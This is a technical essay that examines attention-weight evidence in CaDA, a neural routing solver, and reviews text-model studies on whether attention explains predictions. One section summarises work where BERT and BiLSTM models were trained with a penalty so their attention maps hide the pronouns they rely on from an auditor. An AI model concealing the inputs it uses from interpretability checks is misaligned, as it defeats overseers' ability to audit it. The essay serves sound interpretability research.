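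The upper part of the plot has a different bias, toward heads that concentrate on a few nodes, because a head that spreads its attention evenly over 50 customers has no high weights. A change in one or two of the concentrated heads could cause most of the visible difference between the two solvers.

The layers may also differ. In *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers*, Askari, Teymourian and colleagues (2026) found that the final decoder layers of LEHD, a solver with most of its layers in the decoder, encode a route several stops ahead, which the solver revises at each step. They did not study time windows, and CaDA's layers are in the encoder, but a pattern confined to a few layers would be easy to miss in a plot that pools the layers.

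Among 48 heads plotted separately, some will show a relationship with slack by chance. To check for this, a researcher could choose the heads with the strongest relationship on one set of instances and test them on another.

### The prompt as an additional key

If the prompt receives a share p of a node's attention and the node queries and keys stay the same, every other weight in that row is multiplied by 1 − p. With p at 0.2, a weight of 0.25 falls to 0.20. The plot would have fewer high weights at every level of slack, even if the relative weights among customers had not changed.

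Li and colleagues trained the two solvers separately, so the solvers' queries and keys differ and this calculation does not give the exact effect. It still shows why fewer high weights at the extremes are not enough. The drop there should also be larger than at moderate slack.

To remove the effect, one can divide each weight by the total weight on the other customers in the same row:

A'_ij = A_ij / Σ_m A_im, where m runs over all customers except i

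The new weights sum to 1 in both solvers. Attention to the prompt, the depot or the node itself no longer affects them directly, because adding another key to a softmax does not change the ratios between the existing weights. In rows where the prompt receives nearly all the attention, renormalizing can turn tiny weights into large ones, so the prompt's share is worth reporting as well.

### The missing sparse branch

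Li and colleagues collected weights only from the global layers. They added the sparse branch to focus on the connections most likely to appear in the solution, so that branch is an obvious place to look for an effect of time windows. The global branch might show little sensitivity to slack because the sparse branch already handles it, or the two branches might show opposite patterns.

A plot for the sparse branch could show how often the top-k step keeps an edge at each level of slack. Random selection would keep about half of all edges. The branch cannot perfectly separate legal from illegal edges, because it keeps 25 nodes per row and an average row has only about 16 customers the vehicle can reach legally. Rows for customers that open late have even fewer.

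The experiments on k compared solvers that kept a half, a quarter or an eighth of the nodes. The solver that kept half had the smallest average gap, and the one that kept an eighth did much worse. So a solver could perform well while keeping many nodes, including some at the end of illegal edges. But these averages cover all 16 problems, so they do not isolate the effect on time windows.

### High slack and waiting

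How to interpret low attention to edges with slack above 3 depends on whether good plans avoid those edges. This is uncertain because the reward counts only distance, not waiting.

A researcher could compare CaDA's attention with the routes of a strong conventional solver by running HGS-PyVRP on many instances and calculating how often its plans use the available edges at each level of slack, within bands of equal distance. If the plans rarely use edges with a slack above 3, low attention to those edges would be consistent with good planning. If the plans use them as often as other legal edges of the same length, low attention would not suggest that CaDA understands the problem better. The 100 instances in the plot are too few for this test because they contain only about 150 edges with a slack above 3, and a plan uses a small fraction of all legal edges. The generator can produce thousands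 more instances.

### Untrained networks and shuffled windows

Some patterns may come from the architecture and inputs rather than training. Customers with similar locations and time windows start with similar vectors, so even a network with random parameters may give them similar attention weights. Running the same analysis on several untrained copies of CaDA would show how much of the pattern exists before training, and only the difference between the trained and untrained networks could count as learned.

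Shuffling the time windows tests whether the attention weights depend on which customer has which window. The researcher keeps the distances and attention weights from the original instance, exchanges windows and service times among customers at similar distances from the depot, and recalculates slack. After 1,000 shuffles, the researcher can compare the original difference in attention between legal and illegal edges with the differences that arise by chance. An original difference well outside the range of shuffled differences would show that attention is related to the windows. It could reflect opening times alone, so the comparison of directions would still be needed.

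Most of these tests need little computation. Li and colleagues have released their data and two trained models, one for 50 customers and one for 100. Their instructions do not list a trained model without the prompt, so repeating that comparison may require training one. Training the full 50-customer model took them about 17 hours.

### Solvers with urgency or slack built into attention

CaDA's encoder receives time windows as inputs but not slack values. Some other solvers include a similar quantity directly in the attention calculation, so a plot of their attention against urgency or slack partly reflects the designers' formula.

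Deineko and Kehrt (2024), in *Learn to Solve Vehicle Routing Problems ASAP*, studied deliveries with closing times and a limited number of vehicles. They adapted an earlier method that increases decoder attention to nearby nodes, and added an urgency factor for each customer:

f_j = (travel time to j) / (time left until j closes)

score_j = 10 · (tanh(x_j) + f_j)

Here x_j is the learned match between the current state and customer j. If f_j is above 1, the vehicle cannot arrive in time and the mask removes the customer.

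For example, suppose two customers are each 0.3 from the vehicle. At the speed that Deineko and Kehrt use, the trip takes about 21 time units. If one customer's time window closes in 100 time units and the other's in 400, their urgency factors are 0.21 and 0.05. Even if the learned matches are equal, the final softmax makes the more urgent customer about five times as probable.

Deineko and Kehrt plotted the scores at each step for an instance with ten customers. In the third step, a customer with an early closing time of 139 scored highest, and they attribute this to its closing time and short distance. But their encoder receives only locations and demands. Apart from the mask, closing times affect the choice only through the urgency factor, which would raise the scores of urgent customers even in an untrained network. Seeing what training contributed would require plotting tanh(x_j) and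 f_j separately.

The formula in FAM-Trans leaves more to training. Saito, Higa and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility-Aware Masked Transformer for the Pickup-and-Delivery Problem with Time Windows*, add each node's current slack and its distance from the vehicle to the decoder's keys and values. If h_j is the encoder's vector for node j and D_j contains the slack and distance, the key is

k_j = W·h_j + W'·D_j

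Both matrices are learned, so training can increase the effect of slack, reverse it or nearly remove it. A relationship between attention and slack would show that training had not removed the effect, but the network would not have needed to compute slack itself. Since the key is a sum, the score is the sum of q·W·h_j and q·W'·D_j, where q is the decoder's query. Plotting the second term against slack would show how the solver uses the supplied value.

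Better performance alone would not show this. On 10,000 instances of size 50, FAM-Trans produced 389 infeasible plans when it always chose the most probable next stop, compared with 655 for the Attention Model. When both solvers sampled many plans, FAM-Trans produced 99 infeasible plans and the Attention Model produced 86. Saito and colleagues also changed other parts of the network and trained it with a penalty for missed time windows, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of adding slack to attention.

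## Attention from customers to the depot

For open routes, Li and colleagues made a second plot of A_i0, the attention weight from customer i to the depot, in the basic capacity problem and its open-route version. The sampling, the pooling of heads and layers, and the comparison with a solver without the prompt are the same as for the time-window plot.

On closed routes the depot can follow any customer, but on open routes it never follows one, so Li and colleagues expect more high depot weights on closed routes. As expected, CaDA's weights had a much lower density of high values on open routes. Without the prompt, the solver's weights had similar distributions on both problems. Li and colleagues conclude that the prompt "effectively provides constraint information" and helps the model understand the problem better.

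A good solver needs to treat problems with closed and open routes differently. The plans that HGS-PyVRP finds for 50 customers average 10.37 in length with closed routes and 6.51 with open ones. It is less clear whether a good solver needs to attend less to the depot when routes are open, or whether the solver without the prompt could have shown a difference.

### Weights outside the plotted range

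The plot covers only weights from 0.2 to 0.8. If a head spread a customer's attention evenly over the 51 nodes, the depot would receive about 0.02, roughly a tenth of the plot's minimum. The weights in a row sum to 1 and the softmax makes all of them positive, so at most four nodes in a row can reach 0.2. A depot weight therefore appears in the plot only if the depot is among the top four nodes for that customer in that head.

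This range suits a prediction about high weights, but it can hide a change in the opposite direction. Suppose that on closed routes 5 per cent of depot weights are 0.4 and the rest are 0.02, and that on open routes 2 per cent are 0.4 and the rest are 0.04. The plot would show fewer high weights on open routes, although the mean depot weight would be higher, at 0.047 rather than 0.039. The upper limit can also hide an increase, because weights that rose from 0.6 to 0.95 would leave the plotted range and the plot would show a drop. Weights that high are plausible, because many transformers have attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention but contribute little to the output.

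Li and colleagues smoothed the distribution with a Gaussian kernel, which replaces each observed weight with a small bell curve and adds the curves up:

f(x) = (1 / nh) Σ_m φ((x − a_m) / h)

Here a_1 to a_n are the observed weights, φ is the standard bell curve and h is the bandwidth, set to 0.1. If h is the width of each curve in units of attention, it is five times an equal share, and curves centred on small weights extend well into the plotted range. Suppose 95 per cent of the weights are 0.02 and the rest are spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.8. At x = 0.2, the small weights contribute about 0.75 to the density and the large ones about 0.04. The small weights' contribution becomes negligible only from about x = 0.4 upwards. Some software instead treats the bandwidth as a multiple of the data's standard deviation, which would make the curves narrower and reduce the small weights' effect on the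 plotted range.

Fitting the curve only to weights between 0.2 and 0.8 would avoid this, but the area under the curve would then always be 1, so two problems with very different numbers of high weights could have the same curve. The preprint does not report which weights were used in the fit. The mean depot weight and the share of weights above 0.2 need no smoothing, and together they would show whether attention to the depot fell overall or only among the highest weights.

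### The depot as the next action

Vehicles on open routes don't return to the depot, but the solver still selects the depot (node 0) between routes, so a plan for five customers might be 0, 3, 5, 0, 2, 1, 4. ML4CO-Kit, a software toolkit for routing problems, stores plans as a single list like this and has a setting for open routes.

The masking rules confirm this. CaDA's mask forbids node 0 only directly after another 0. *RouteFinder*'s mask forbids it only when the vehicle is already at the depot and customers remain unserved. For open routes, *RouteFinder* drops the check that the vehicle can get back in time and within any length limit, but leaves the depot available. RL4CO, a software library for training routing solvers, notes that one can model open routes by setting the cost of every return edge to zero.

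Limited vehicle capacity forces the solver to select node 0 repeatedly. Demand averages 5 units per customer, so 50 customers order about 250 units, and each vehicle holds 40. A typical plan therefore needs at least seven routes, and the solver must select node 0 at least six times before the last route begins. When no remaining customer's demand fits in the vehicle, the mask leaves node 0 as the only choice, whether routes are open or closed.

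Open routes can even give the solver more reason to select the depot. Consider cutting a route between customers i and j, so that one vehicle stops at i and another drives from the depot to j. The change in total length is

closed routes: d_i0 + d_0j − d_ij

open routes: d_0j − d_ij

Cutting a closed route between i and j never saves distance, because driving from i to j through the depot is never shorter than driving directly. But if routes are open, the cut saves distance whenever j is closer to the depot than to i. In the earlier two-customer example, the best open plan therefore has node 0 after customer 1, while the closed plan has customer 2 there.

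The depot's position still matters when routes are open, because every vehicle starts there and whether to start a new route depends on comparing d_0j with d_ij.

If attention is higher between neighbours in the finished routes, as Li and colleagues assume, then a weaker form of the prediction holds, and attention to the depot should fall on open routes but not vanish. A closed route with at least two customers has two of them next to the depot, the first and the last, while an open route has only one. If seven such closed routes become open, the number of customers next to the depot falls from 14 to 7. Attention to the depot should fall less if the open plan has more routes.

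The depot can also carry information about the whole problem. In *RouteFinder*'s encoder, the depot's input contains its coordinates, its closing time, the limit on route length and two flags, one of them for open routes. Customer inputs have no such flag, so this information can reach the customer representations only through attention to the depot. Such a solver might need strong attention to the depot because routes are open. In CaDA, the prompt can supply the same information, so it might not need to come through the depot. Lower attention to the depot would then reflect where the designers put the flag as much as anything about return trips.

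### Whether the flag reaches the encoder without the prompt

In the preprint's definition of the node inputs, time windows add attributes to the customers, a length limit adds one to the depot, and open routes add none. Under this definition, the open-route flag can reach the encoder only through the prompt.

If the released code follows the definition, the encoder of the solver without the prompt receives identical inputs for the closed and open versions of an instance. It must therefore compute identical attention weights for both, whether or not it has been trained. The two attention distributions could differ only because Li and colleagues drew different instances for the two problems. The similarity between the distributions would then be no evidence that training had failed to teach the encoder about open routes.

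The result would be more informative if the code also puts the flag in the depot's input, as *RouteFinder* does. The encoder could then distinguish the two problems without the prompt, so similar distributions would suggest that the model learned to make little use of the flag in depot attention. Anyone citing the comparison should first check CaDA's repository to see whether the depot's input includes the flag.

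A solver can plan open routes fairly well even if its encoder attention does not respond to the open-route flag, because the decoder can receive the flag separately. CaDA's decoder receives its own flag at every step, even when the prompt is removed. According to *RouteFinder*, two earlier solvers for several routing problems, MTPOMO and MVMoE, supply such flags only to the decoder. On open routes with 50 customers, Li and colleagues measured optimality gaps of 3.2 per cent for MTPOMO, 3.0 per cent for MVMoE and 2.5 per cent for CaDA.

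For CaDA, too, some difference between the two problems was almost certain, because the prompt is an extra key in every row and its vector depends on the flag. If the flag enters only through the prompt, it can change only the prompt's share of attention in the first layer, where the node vectors are still the same for both problems. In each of the eight first-layer heads, any drop in attention to the depot is therefore matched by the same proportional drop for every other node. The encoder can lower the depot's weight relative to the other nodes only from the second layer on, after the prompt has altered the node vectors.

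A difference alone is weak evidence of learning, because an untrained network with a prompt would also have one. The size and direction of the difference are more informative, provided that the drop is specific to the depot.

### A paired test of the open-route flag

The depot plot has an advantage over the time-window plot because a researcher can run an experiment, changing the open-route flag and keeping everything else the same. Any change in attention must then come from the flag. In the time-window plot, slack depends on both distance and opening times, so a pattern in attention could come from either.

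It is unclear whether Li and colleagues compared the same customers across problems. Their results suggest that the test sets for different problems share customers. For 50 customers, HGS-PyVRP's average length is 6.507 for open routes with or without a length limit, and 10.510 for both when time windows are added. Separate random sets of 1,000 instances would rarely agree so closely. However, 100 instances drawn at random from each set could still contain different customers.

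A paired test would remove the doubt: the researcher encodes each instance with the open-route flag off and then on, and compares the same customer's attention to the depot in the same head. Existing software makes this easy. In *MTVRP*, RL4CO's tutorial on its environment for multiple routing problems, the closed and open presets differ only in the open-route setting. The training method in *RouteFinder* also creates different problems from one set of instances by switching constraints on and off.

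Renormalizing the weights, as for the time-window plot, removes the prompt's direct effect. If B_i0 is the depot's share of the attention that customer i gives to all 51 nodes, the change for that customer is

D_i = log(B_i0 with open routes / B_i0 with closed routes)

A negative D_i means that the depot lost attention relative to the other nodes. If the flag enters only through the prompt, D_i must be zero in the first layer, apart from rounding. Any other value there would show that the flag also reaches the node inputs, so the test also checks how the code passes in the flag.

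Pairing also makes small effects easier to detect. The depot is sometimes near the centre of the square and sometimes in a corner, which probably affects how much attention it receives. Suppose the mean depot weight varies between instances with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the flag lowers it by 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.01. With 100 different instances for each problem, the standard error of the difference is about 0.007, so the effect would be hard to distinguish from chance. With 100 pairs, the standard error is 0.001 and the effect would be clear.

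CaDA's 16 problems form eight pairs, and the two problems in each pair differ only in whether routes are open. Li and colleagues plotted one pair. Repeating the test on the other seven would show whether the drop in attention to the depot also occurs in problems with time windows, backhauls and length limits.

A drop in all eight pairs would still not show that CaDA's attention reflects the missing return trip. One control is to add a length limit to the closed-route instances. The return trip counts towards the limit, so there is no obvious reason for attention to the depot to fall. If it falls as much as it does for open routes, the encoder may respond this way to any additional constraint.

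As another control, a researcher could solve both versions of each instance with HGS-PyVRP and pick out the customers that are next to the depot in the closed plan but not in the open one. If Li and colleagues' premise is right, D_i should be lowest for these customers. Customers at similar distances from the depot that are next to it in both plans should show little change. A uniform drop across all customers would show that the flag affects attention, but not that the effect is related to which trips the vehicles make.

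The paired test also does not show whether the change in attention affects the routes. Switching the problem from closed to open also changes the decoder's flag, so a change in the routes could come from the decoder alone.

Li and colleagues ran one experiment in which they varied only the prompt and recorded the routes. They took 101 closed-route instances from CVRPLIB, a public benchmark collection, and solved each with all 32 possible prompts, keeping the shortest plan. The average gap fell from 4.17 to 3.32 per cent, so the prompt does influence the solver's routes. Only one of the 32 prompts describes these instances correctly, and the 16 that mark capacity as inactive match no problem in CaDA's training. The improvement means that on some instances an incorrect prompt led to a shorter plan than the correct one, which is hard to explain if the prompt only indicates which constraints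 apply.

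## Experiments on whether attention weights explain a model's output

Both CaDA plots rest on the assumption that a node with a large attention weight affects the solver's output more than a node with a small one. Most tests of this assumption have used text models. From 2019 onwards, several groups altered, erased or retrained these models' attention weights and recorded how the predictions changed. Their results largely agree, but they drew different conclusions, partly because they defined "explanation" differently.

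### Different weights, same prediction

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) asked whether attention weights faithfully explain a model's prediction, meaning that they show why the model made it. They expected faithful weights to agree with other measures of each word's importance, and they expected very different weights to produce a different prediction.

Their main model used a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that processes a text in both directions and outputs one vector per word. A single attention layer averages these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. The tasks included judging film reviews, identifying diabetes from hospital notes and answering questions about news articles.

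To test the first property, they ranked the words of each text by attention weight, by gradient (how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in a word's input) and by leave-one-out (how much the prediction changes when the word is removed). On film reviews, the average Kendall correlation between attention and gradients was 0.37, which means the two rankings put about two thirds of word pairs in the same order. Unrelated rankings would agree on half. On newsgroup posts, the correlation was only about 0.1. On nearly all datasets, gradients and leave-one-out agreed better with each other than with attention.

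The correlation between attention weights and gradients on film reviews rose to about 0.65 with a simpler encoder that processes each word separately. Each output vector of the BiLSTM can contain information from the whole text, so a weight on one position does not correspond to a single word. Jain and Wallace suspect that this is why the agreement was weaker with the BiLSTM.

To test the second property, they kept the trained network fixed and changed only the attention weights. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times, and also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the prediction by at most 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised the word "waste" and the altered weights emphasised "was", but the model's output was 0.01 both times. Random shuffling changed that output by a median of 0.006. Patients whom the model classed as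 diabetic were an exception, as changing the weights often changed their predictions, probably because a few words in the notes reveal the diagnosis.

Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients are not a ground truth, and that many irrelevant words in a long text could lower the correlations. They also accept that a prediction may have several adequate explanations, in which case finding a second set of weights does not discredit the first.

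### Erasing the largest weights

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) applied a lower standard. They tested only whether the weights rank the importance of the vectors that enter the attention layer, not whether those vectors still correspond to particular words. They set selected weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1 and reran the final layer.

One of the models tested classifies a document by attending over its sentences. Erasing the largest attention weight changed the predicted class in 9 to 14 per cent of documents, depending on the dataset, compared with about 2 to 5 per cent for a random weight. The largest weight therefore mattered more often than a random one, but for most documents the model reached the same decision without it.

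Serrano and Smith then erased weights one at a time until the class changed, first from the largest weight down and then in the order of the gradients. In every model with an encoder, the gradient order changed the class with fewer erasures at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. In models without an encoder, the attention order did about as well as the gradient order or better. Like Jain and Wallace, they conclude that a recurrent encoder spreads the evidence over many positions. CaDA's encoder can do the same, because every node exchanges information with every other node from the first layer on.

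### Trained adversaries and a diagnostic test

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the altered weights, because Jain and Wallace had chosen them separately for each text, after training, and no trained model had produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one.

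"Attention is not not Explanation" first tested whether the tasks needed attention by training models that weighted all words equally. On newsgroup posts, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.942 to 0.934. On the diabetes task it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. The paper dropped the news datasets on the grounds that attention doesn't explain a model's output if the task doesn't need it.

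Next, they trained eight copies of the same model from different random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary without manipulation. The weights varied a great deal for patients without diabetes, which makes the altered weights for those patients less remarkable.

They then trained complete models to imitate the original model's predictions while using different weights. The training loss was

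loss = (difference in predictions) − λ · (difference in attention weights)

where a larger λ puts more emphasis on changing the weights. On film reviews, one such adversary had an F1 score of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original. Its weights differed from the original ones by 0.41 on a scale that ends at 0.69 (the Jensen-Shannon divergence). A trained model can thus make almost the same predictions with quite different weights, although the differences were smaller than those Jain and Wallace found by adjusting each text separately.

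In the last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether the adversary's attention weights are as useful as the original ones. They gave each set to a small network that processes every word in isolation, and trained the network on the same task with those attention weights fixed. The table shows the network's F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Film reviews | Short review sentences | Diabetes | Anaemia |
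|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal weights | 0.863 | 0.812 | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| original model | 0.905 | 0.824 | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| adversary | 0.700 | 0.592 | 0.503 | 0.932 |

On film reviews, the adversary's predictions were as accurate as the original model's, but its weights guided a different network less well than equal weights did. The original weights therefore carried information about which words matter that the different network could use. The anaemia results were the exception to this pattern.

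Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention weights explain a model's output depends on the kind of explanation. A plausible explanation gives people a reasonable account of a decision, and a second account does not refute it. A faithful explanation has to reflect how the model reached the decision, and they agree that the adversaries are a reason for caution about treating attention weights as faithful.

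Later experiments showed that the difficulty of training adversaries depends on the task and on how the original model was trained. In *Staying True to Your Word* (2020), adversaries were harder to find when the original model had also learned to predict missing words. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that training an adversary produced different attention weights for classification, but not for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

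### Models trained to hide what they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, considered an auditor who sees little attention on a word and concludes that the model does not use it. They trained models to mislead such an auditor by adding a penalty to the loss:

penalty = −λ · log(1 − m)

Here m is the total attention on a list of forbidden words. The penalty is zero when these words receive no attention and grows without limit as m approaches 1.

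In one task, Pruthi and colleagues trained BERT, a transformer for text, to infer a person's gender from a biography. The correct label depended entirely on the pronouns, and BERT's accuracy was 100 per cent with them and 72.8 per cent without them. After normal training, the pronouns received 81 per cent of the measured attention. When training penalised attention to the pronouns, they received less than 0.001 per cent, yet accuracy was still 99.9 per cent.

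The models compensated in several ways. A BiLSTM moved the information to neighbouring positions before the attention layer, and still classified over 99 per cent of biographies correctly after Pruthi and colleagues set the pronouns' weights to zero. A simpler model without an encoder could not move information between words, so it learned longer vectors for the pronouns, and a tiny weight still had a large effect.

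The method also worked on tasks that output a sequence, which are closer to routing. A network trained to reverse a list of symbols normally placed 94 per cent of its attention on the correct input symbol. With the penalty, that share was 0.01 per cent and accuracy was 99.8 per cent. A network with equal attention weights reached only 88.1 per cent accuracy, so the penalised network was using its attention in some other way.

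These results show that a low attention weight is poor evidence that a network ignores an input. A solver that attends little to the depot on open routes may still depend heavily on the depot's position. The results do not make a misleading map likely for CaDA, though, because Li and colleagues trained it to shorten routes, not to hide which inputs it uses.

### Large weights on small vectors

An attention head adds up vectors, and the size of each contribution depends on both the weight and the vector. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the head's contribution to node i as

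y_i = Σ_j A_ij f(x_j)

where f(x_j) is the value vector of node j after the head's output matrix. They propose measuring the length of A_ij f(x_j) instead of A_ij alone. Suppose the depot has a weight of 0.60 and a vector of length 0.1, and a customer has a weight of 0.05 and a vector of length 2. The depot then contributes a vector of length 0.06 and the customer one of length 0.10, although the customer's weight is twelve times smaller.

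In BERT, the largest discrepancy was for special tokens. Earlier researchers had found that the separator token, which follows each passage in the input, attracts very large weights. Kobayashi and colleagues found that its vectors were short and that their length had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the weight, so the two largely cancelled out. For ordinary words the correlation was −0.06, though the length still varied, typically by about 22 per cent around its average within a head.

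This problem affects CaDA's two plots differently. Within one head and one instance, f(x_j) is the same for every node that attends to customer j, so its length scales legal and illegal edges into that customer equally. Comparing legal and illegal edges into the same customer therefore removes the effect of length. Length can still distort the depot plot, because all its weights multiply the depot's own vector, which may change in length when routes become open.

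### Attention sinks in a routing map

The separator token in BERT is an example of an attention sink. One explanation of sinks is that the softmax makes the weights in a row sum to 1, so a head cannot give every token a low weight when none is relevant. It can get nearly the same result by putting most of the weight on a token with a short value vector. The small contributions that Kobayashi and colleagues measured support this explanation, as does an earlier finding they cite that changing the weights on the separator had little effect on BERT's predictions.

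In CaDA, the depot and the constraint prompt are natural candidates for an attention sink, because every instance has both and neither is a customer. A sink at the depot would appear in a head's attention map as a bright column, with high weights from most customers regardless of their time windows. If the sink were at the prompt, a map of the 51 nodes would leave it out, and the only sign of it would be rows whose weights sum to much less than 1.

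Sinks could also explain the depot plot. In the solver without the prompt, the depot is the only one of the two candidate sinks left. If idle heads put their weight on it, its weights would be high on both closed and open routes, giving the similar distributions that Li and colleagues found. With the prompt, some of that weight could move to the prompt, and how much might depend on which constraints are active. The depot's weights would then differ between the two problems for reasons unrelated to return trips.

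This is only a hypothesis, but a researcher can easily check it by plotting the length of A_i0 f(x_0) next to A_i0, and doing the same for the prompt. If the depot is a sink, its weights will be high and its contributions small. If both are high, the sink explanation is wrong, because the customers are receiving substantial information from the depot.

### Mixing across layers

After the first layer, an attention weight on customer j applies to a vector that also carries information from other nodes. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, studied the effect of this mixing in a transformer with the same dimensions as CaDA's global branch. The model predicted from the beginning of a sentence whether the next verb was singular or plural, with 96 per cent accuracy.

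One experiment measured each word's importance by replacing it with an "unknown" token and recording the change in the predicted probability. It then correlated these changes with the attention weights of the position from which the model makes its prediction.

| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| raw weights | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
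| rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

The correlations varied widely between sentences, but on average the raw weights were a good guide only in the first layer. Rollout is Abnar and Zuidema's correction for mixing. It averages the heads in each layer, allows for the part of each vector that passes through unchanged, and multiplies the layers together:

A' = 0.5 · A + 0.5 · I

R = A'_6 · A'_5 · … · A'_1

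where I is the identity matrix. For example, suppose customer 2 gives customer 3 a weight of 0.6 in the first layer, and customer 1 gives customer 2 a weight of 0.5 in the second. The adjusted weights are 0.30 and 0.25, so this path carries a share of 0.075 from customer 3 to customer 1, even if customer 1 never attends to customer 3 directly. An ordinary attention map of the second layer would assign that share to customer 2.

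Rollout is an approximation because it ignores the value vectors and the feed-forward networks. In a larger pretrained sentiment model, neither rollout nor the raw attention weights had a correlation above 0.13 with gradients. In CaDA, rollout over the global branch would also miss everything the sparse branch contributes at the end of each layer.

Positions can still be identified after mixing. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, used gradients to estimate how much of each vector in BERT comes from the word at its own position. The median share was 31 per cent after the first layer and 11 per cent after the twelfth. In the last layer, that word was still the largest single contributor in 70 per cent of cases, and a linear transformation could identify 93 per cent of the words from the final vectors. An attention map from CaDA's later layers could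 therefore still be related to individual customers, but the weight on a customer would also reflect information that the customer's vector had taken in from other positions.

The first layer avoids this problem, so its eight matrices are worth plotting separately from the other 40. However, it cannot compute slack exactly. Its queries and keys are linear functions of the nodes' raw inputs, so each term in a score contains at most one number from each node. The score can include customer j's closing time and service time but can only approximate the straight-line distance between i and j. Later layers can combine the inputs in more complex ways, but their weights then refer to mixtures.

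### The 35 free directions in a row of CaDA's weights

Brunner and colleagues also proved that when a text is long enough, infinitely many sets of attention weights give a head the same output. For example, if a head attends to three nodes whose value vectors are the single numbers 1, 2 and 3, the weights 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 2, and so do the weights 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. If the edge to the first node is illegal, the weight on that edge can therefore double without affecting anything the network computes afterwards.

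For CaDA with 50 customers, each row of weights covers 52 keys, including the prompt. The 128 numbers in each vector are divided among eight heads, so a value vector in one head has 16. Let δ_j be the change in node i's weight on key j. The head's output and the sum of the weights stay the same if

Σ_j δ_j v_j = 0

Σ_j δ_j = 0

The first line contains 16 equations, one for each number in the value vector, and the second adds one more. With 52 unknowns, this leaves at least 52 − 17 = 35 independent directions of change, and more if some of the equations are redundant. With 100 customers the minimum is 85, and with 15 or fewer this count doesn't guarantee any.

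The weights must also be positive, which limits how far they can move. In the example, the middle weight can fall from 0.6 only as far as 0, when the other two each reach 0.5. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so they can always move at least slightly when a free direction exists. But if one customer has nearly all the weight, the weights can change a lot only when other nodes' value vectors average to roughly that customer's. Rows with one dominant weight, which supply the highest points in CaDA's plots, may therefore have little freedom in practice.

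Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, point out that Brunner and colleagues' proof allows any positive weights that sum to 1, whereas a head can produce only weights that some set of queries and keys generates. In CaDA, queries and keys also have 16 numbers each. If the keys stay fixed and only node i's query changes, there are 16 numbers to choose and 16 outputs to match, so the weights generally can't change gradually without changing the head's output.

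If all queries and keys can change together, a similar count shows that the attention weights can vary considerably without changing the outputs. The 51 node queries and 52 keys contain 1,648 numbers, but 272 degrees of freedom have no effect on the weights, 16 because adding the same vector to every key shifts all scores in a row equally, and 256 because the queries can cancel any invertible linear transformation of the keys. Keeping the 51 outputs fixed removes another 816, leaving about 560 directions in which the weights can vary. If the weights did not have to come from queries and keys, there would be 51 × 35 = 1,785. This fits Bhardwaj and colleagues' general conclusion that attention weights are more tightly determined than Brunner and colleagues' proof suggests, but still not unique.

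The count applies to one head on one instance. A trained solver must use the same matrices on every instance, which restricts it much further, and it computes only one set of weights for each instance. The result means that some of the variation in an attention map may have no effect on the routes, and the map does not show which part, though this does not make the computed weights wrong.

Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the output, and call the remainder effective attention. In BERT, the effective and raw weights were identical for texts of up to 64 tokens and diverged on longer ones. The peak at the separator token in the middle layers disappeared in the effective weights. For CaDA, the effective and raw weights would start to diverge at 15 customers.

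Effective attention could be plotted against slack, but it is harder to interpret than the raw weights. It can be negative, and it need not sum to 1. In the three-node example, both sets of weights have the same effective attention, 0.14, 0.29 and 0.43. The third node's effective attention is the largest only because its value vector is the longest. A pattern that appears in plots of both effective attention and the raw weights would be more convincing than one that appears with the raw weights alone.

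### From text classifiers to routing encoders

Jain and Wallace found that a text classifier can reach nearly the same prediction with different attention weights, and Wiegreffe and Pinter found the same. Whether this disqualifies attention as an explanation is still disputed and depends on how "explanation" is defined. Recent work with attention tends to make narrower claims. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses words such as "influence" only for what the rollout matrix encodes, not for the exact course of a transformer's internal vectors. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) treats rollout as a direct reading of how information moves through an image classifier, but notes that rollout is not specific to the class the model chooses. Encoder attention in a routing solver has a similar limitation, since it is not specific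 to any next stop.

The effects of value vectors, mixing and free directions follow from the attention formula, so they apply to both CaDA and BERT, though their size in CaDA is unknown. The experimental findings are less certain to apply to CaDA, because routing differs from text classification in ways that could make the attention weights more or less informative.

A film review often expresses the same opinion several times, so a classifier can lose one sentence and still get the answer right, but a routing problem gives each customer's closing time only once. A plan for 50 customers also contains more than 50 choices, while a sentiment classifier makes one. Serrano and Smith warn that almost any change might alter the decision when there are many possible outputs. Shuffled weights could therefore disturb a routing solver more than a text classifier. However, most of the 2019 experiments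 used a single attention layer directly before the prediction, while CaDA's layers, branches and decoder give information many more ways to bypass any one weight.

Two of Wiegreffe and Pinter's checks would be easy to apply to CaDA. One is to retrain it with equal attention weights in the global branch. If the optimality gap hardly changes, the solver does not need the learned weights there, and their relationship with slack reveals little about how it plans. The other is to train several copies with the prompt and several without it, each from a different random initialization. A difference in the plots between solvers with and without the prompt is informative only if it is larger than the differences among copies of the same kind. Training eight copies of each kind, at about 17 hours per copy, would take roughly 270 hours.

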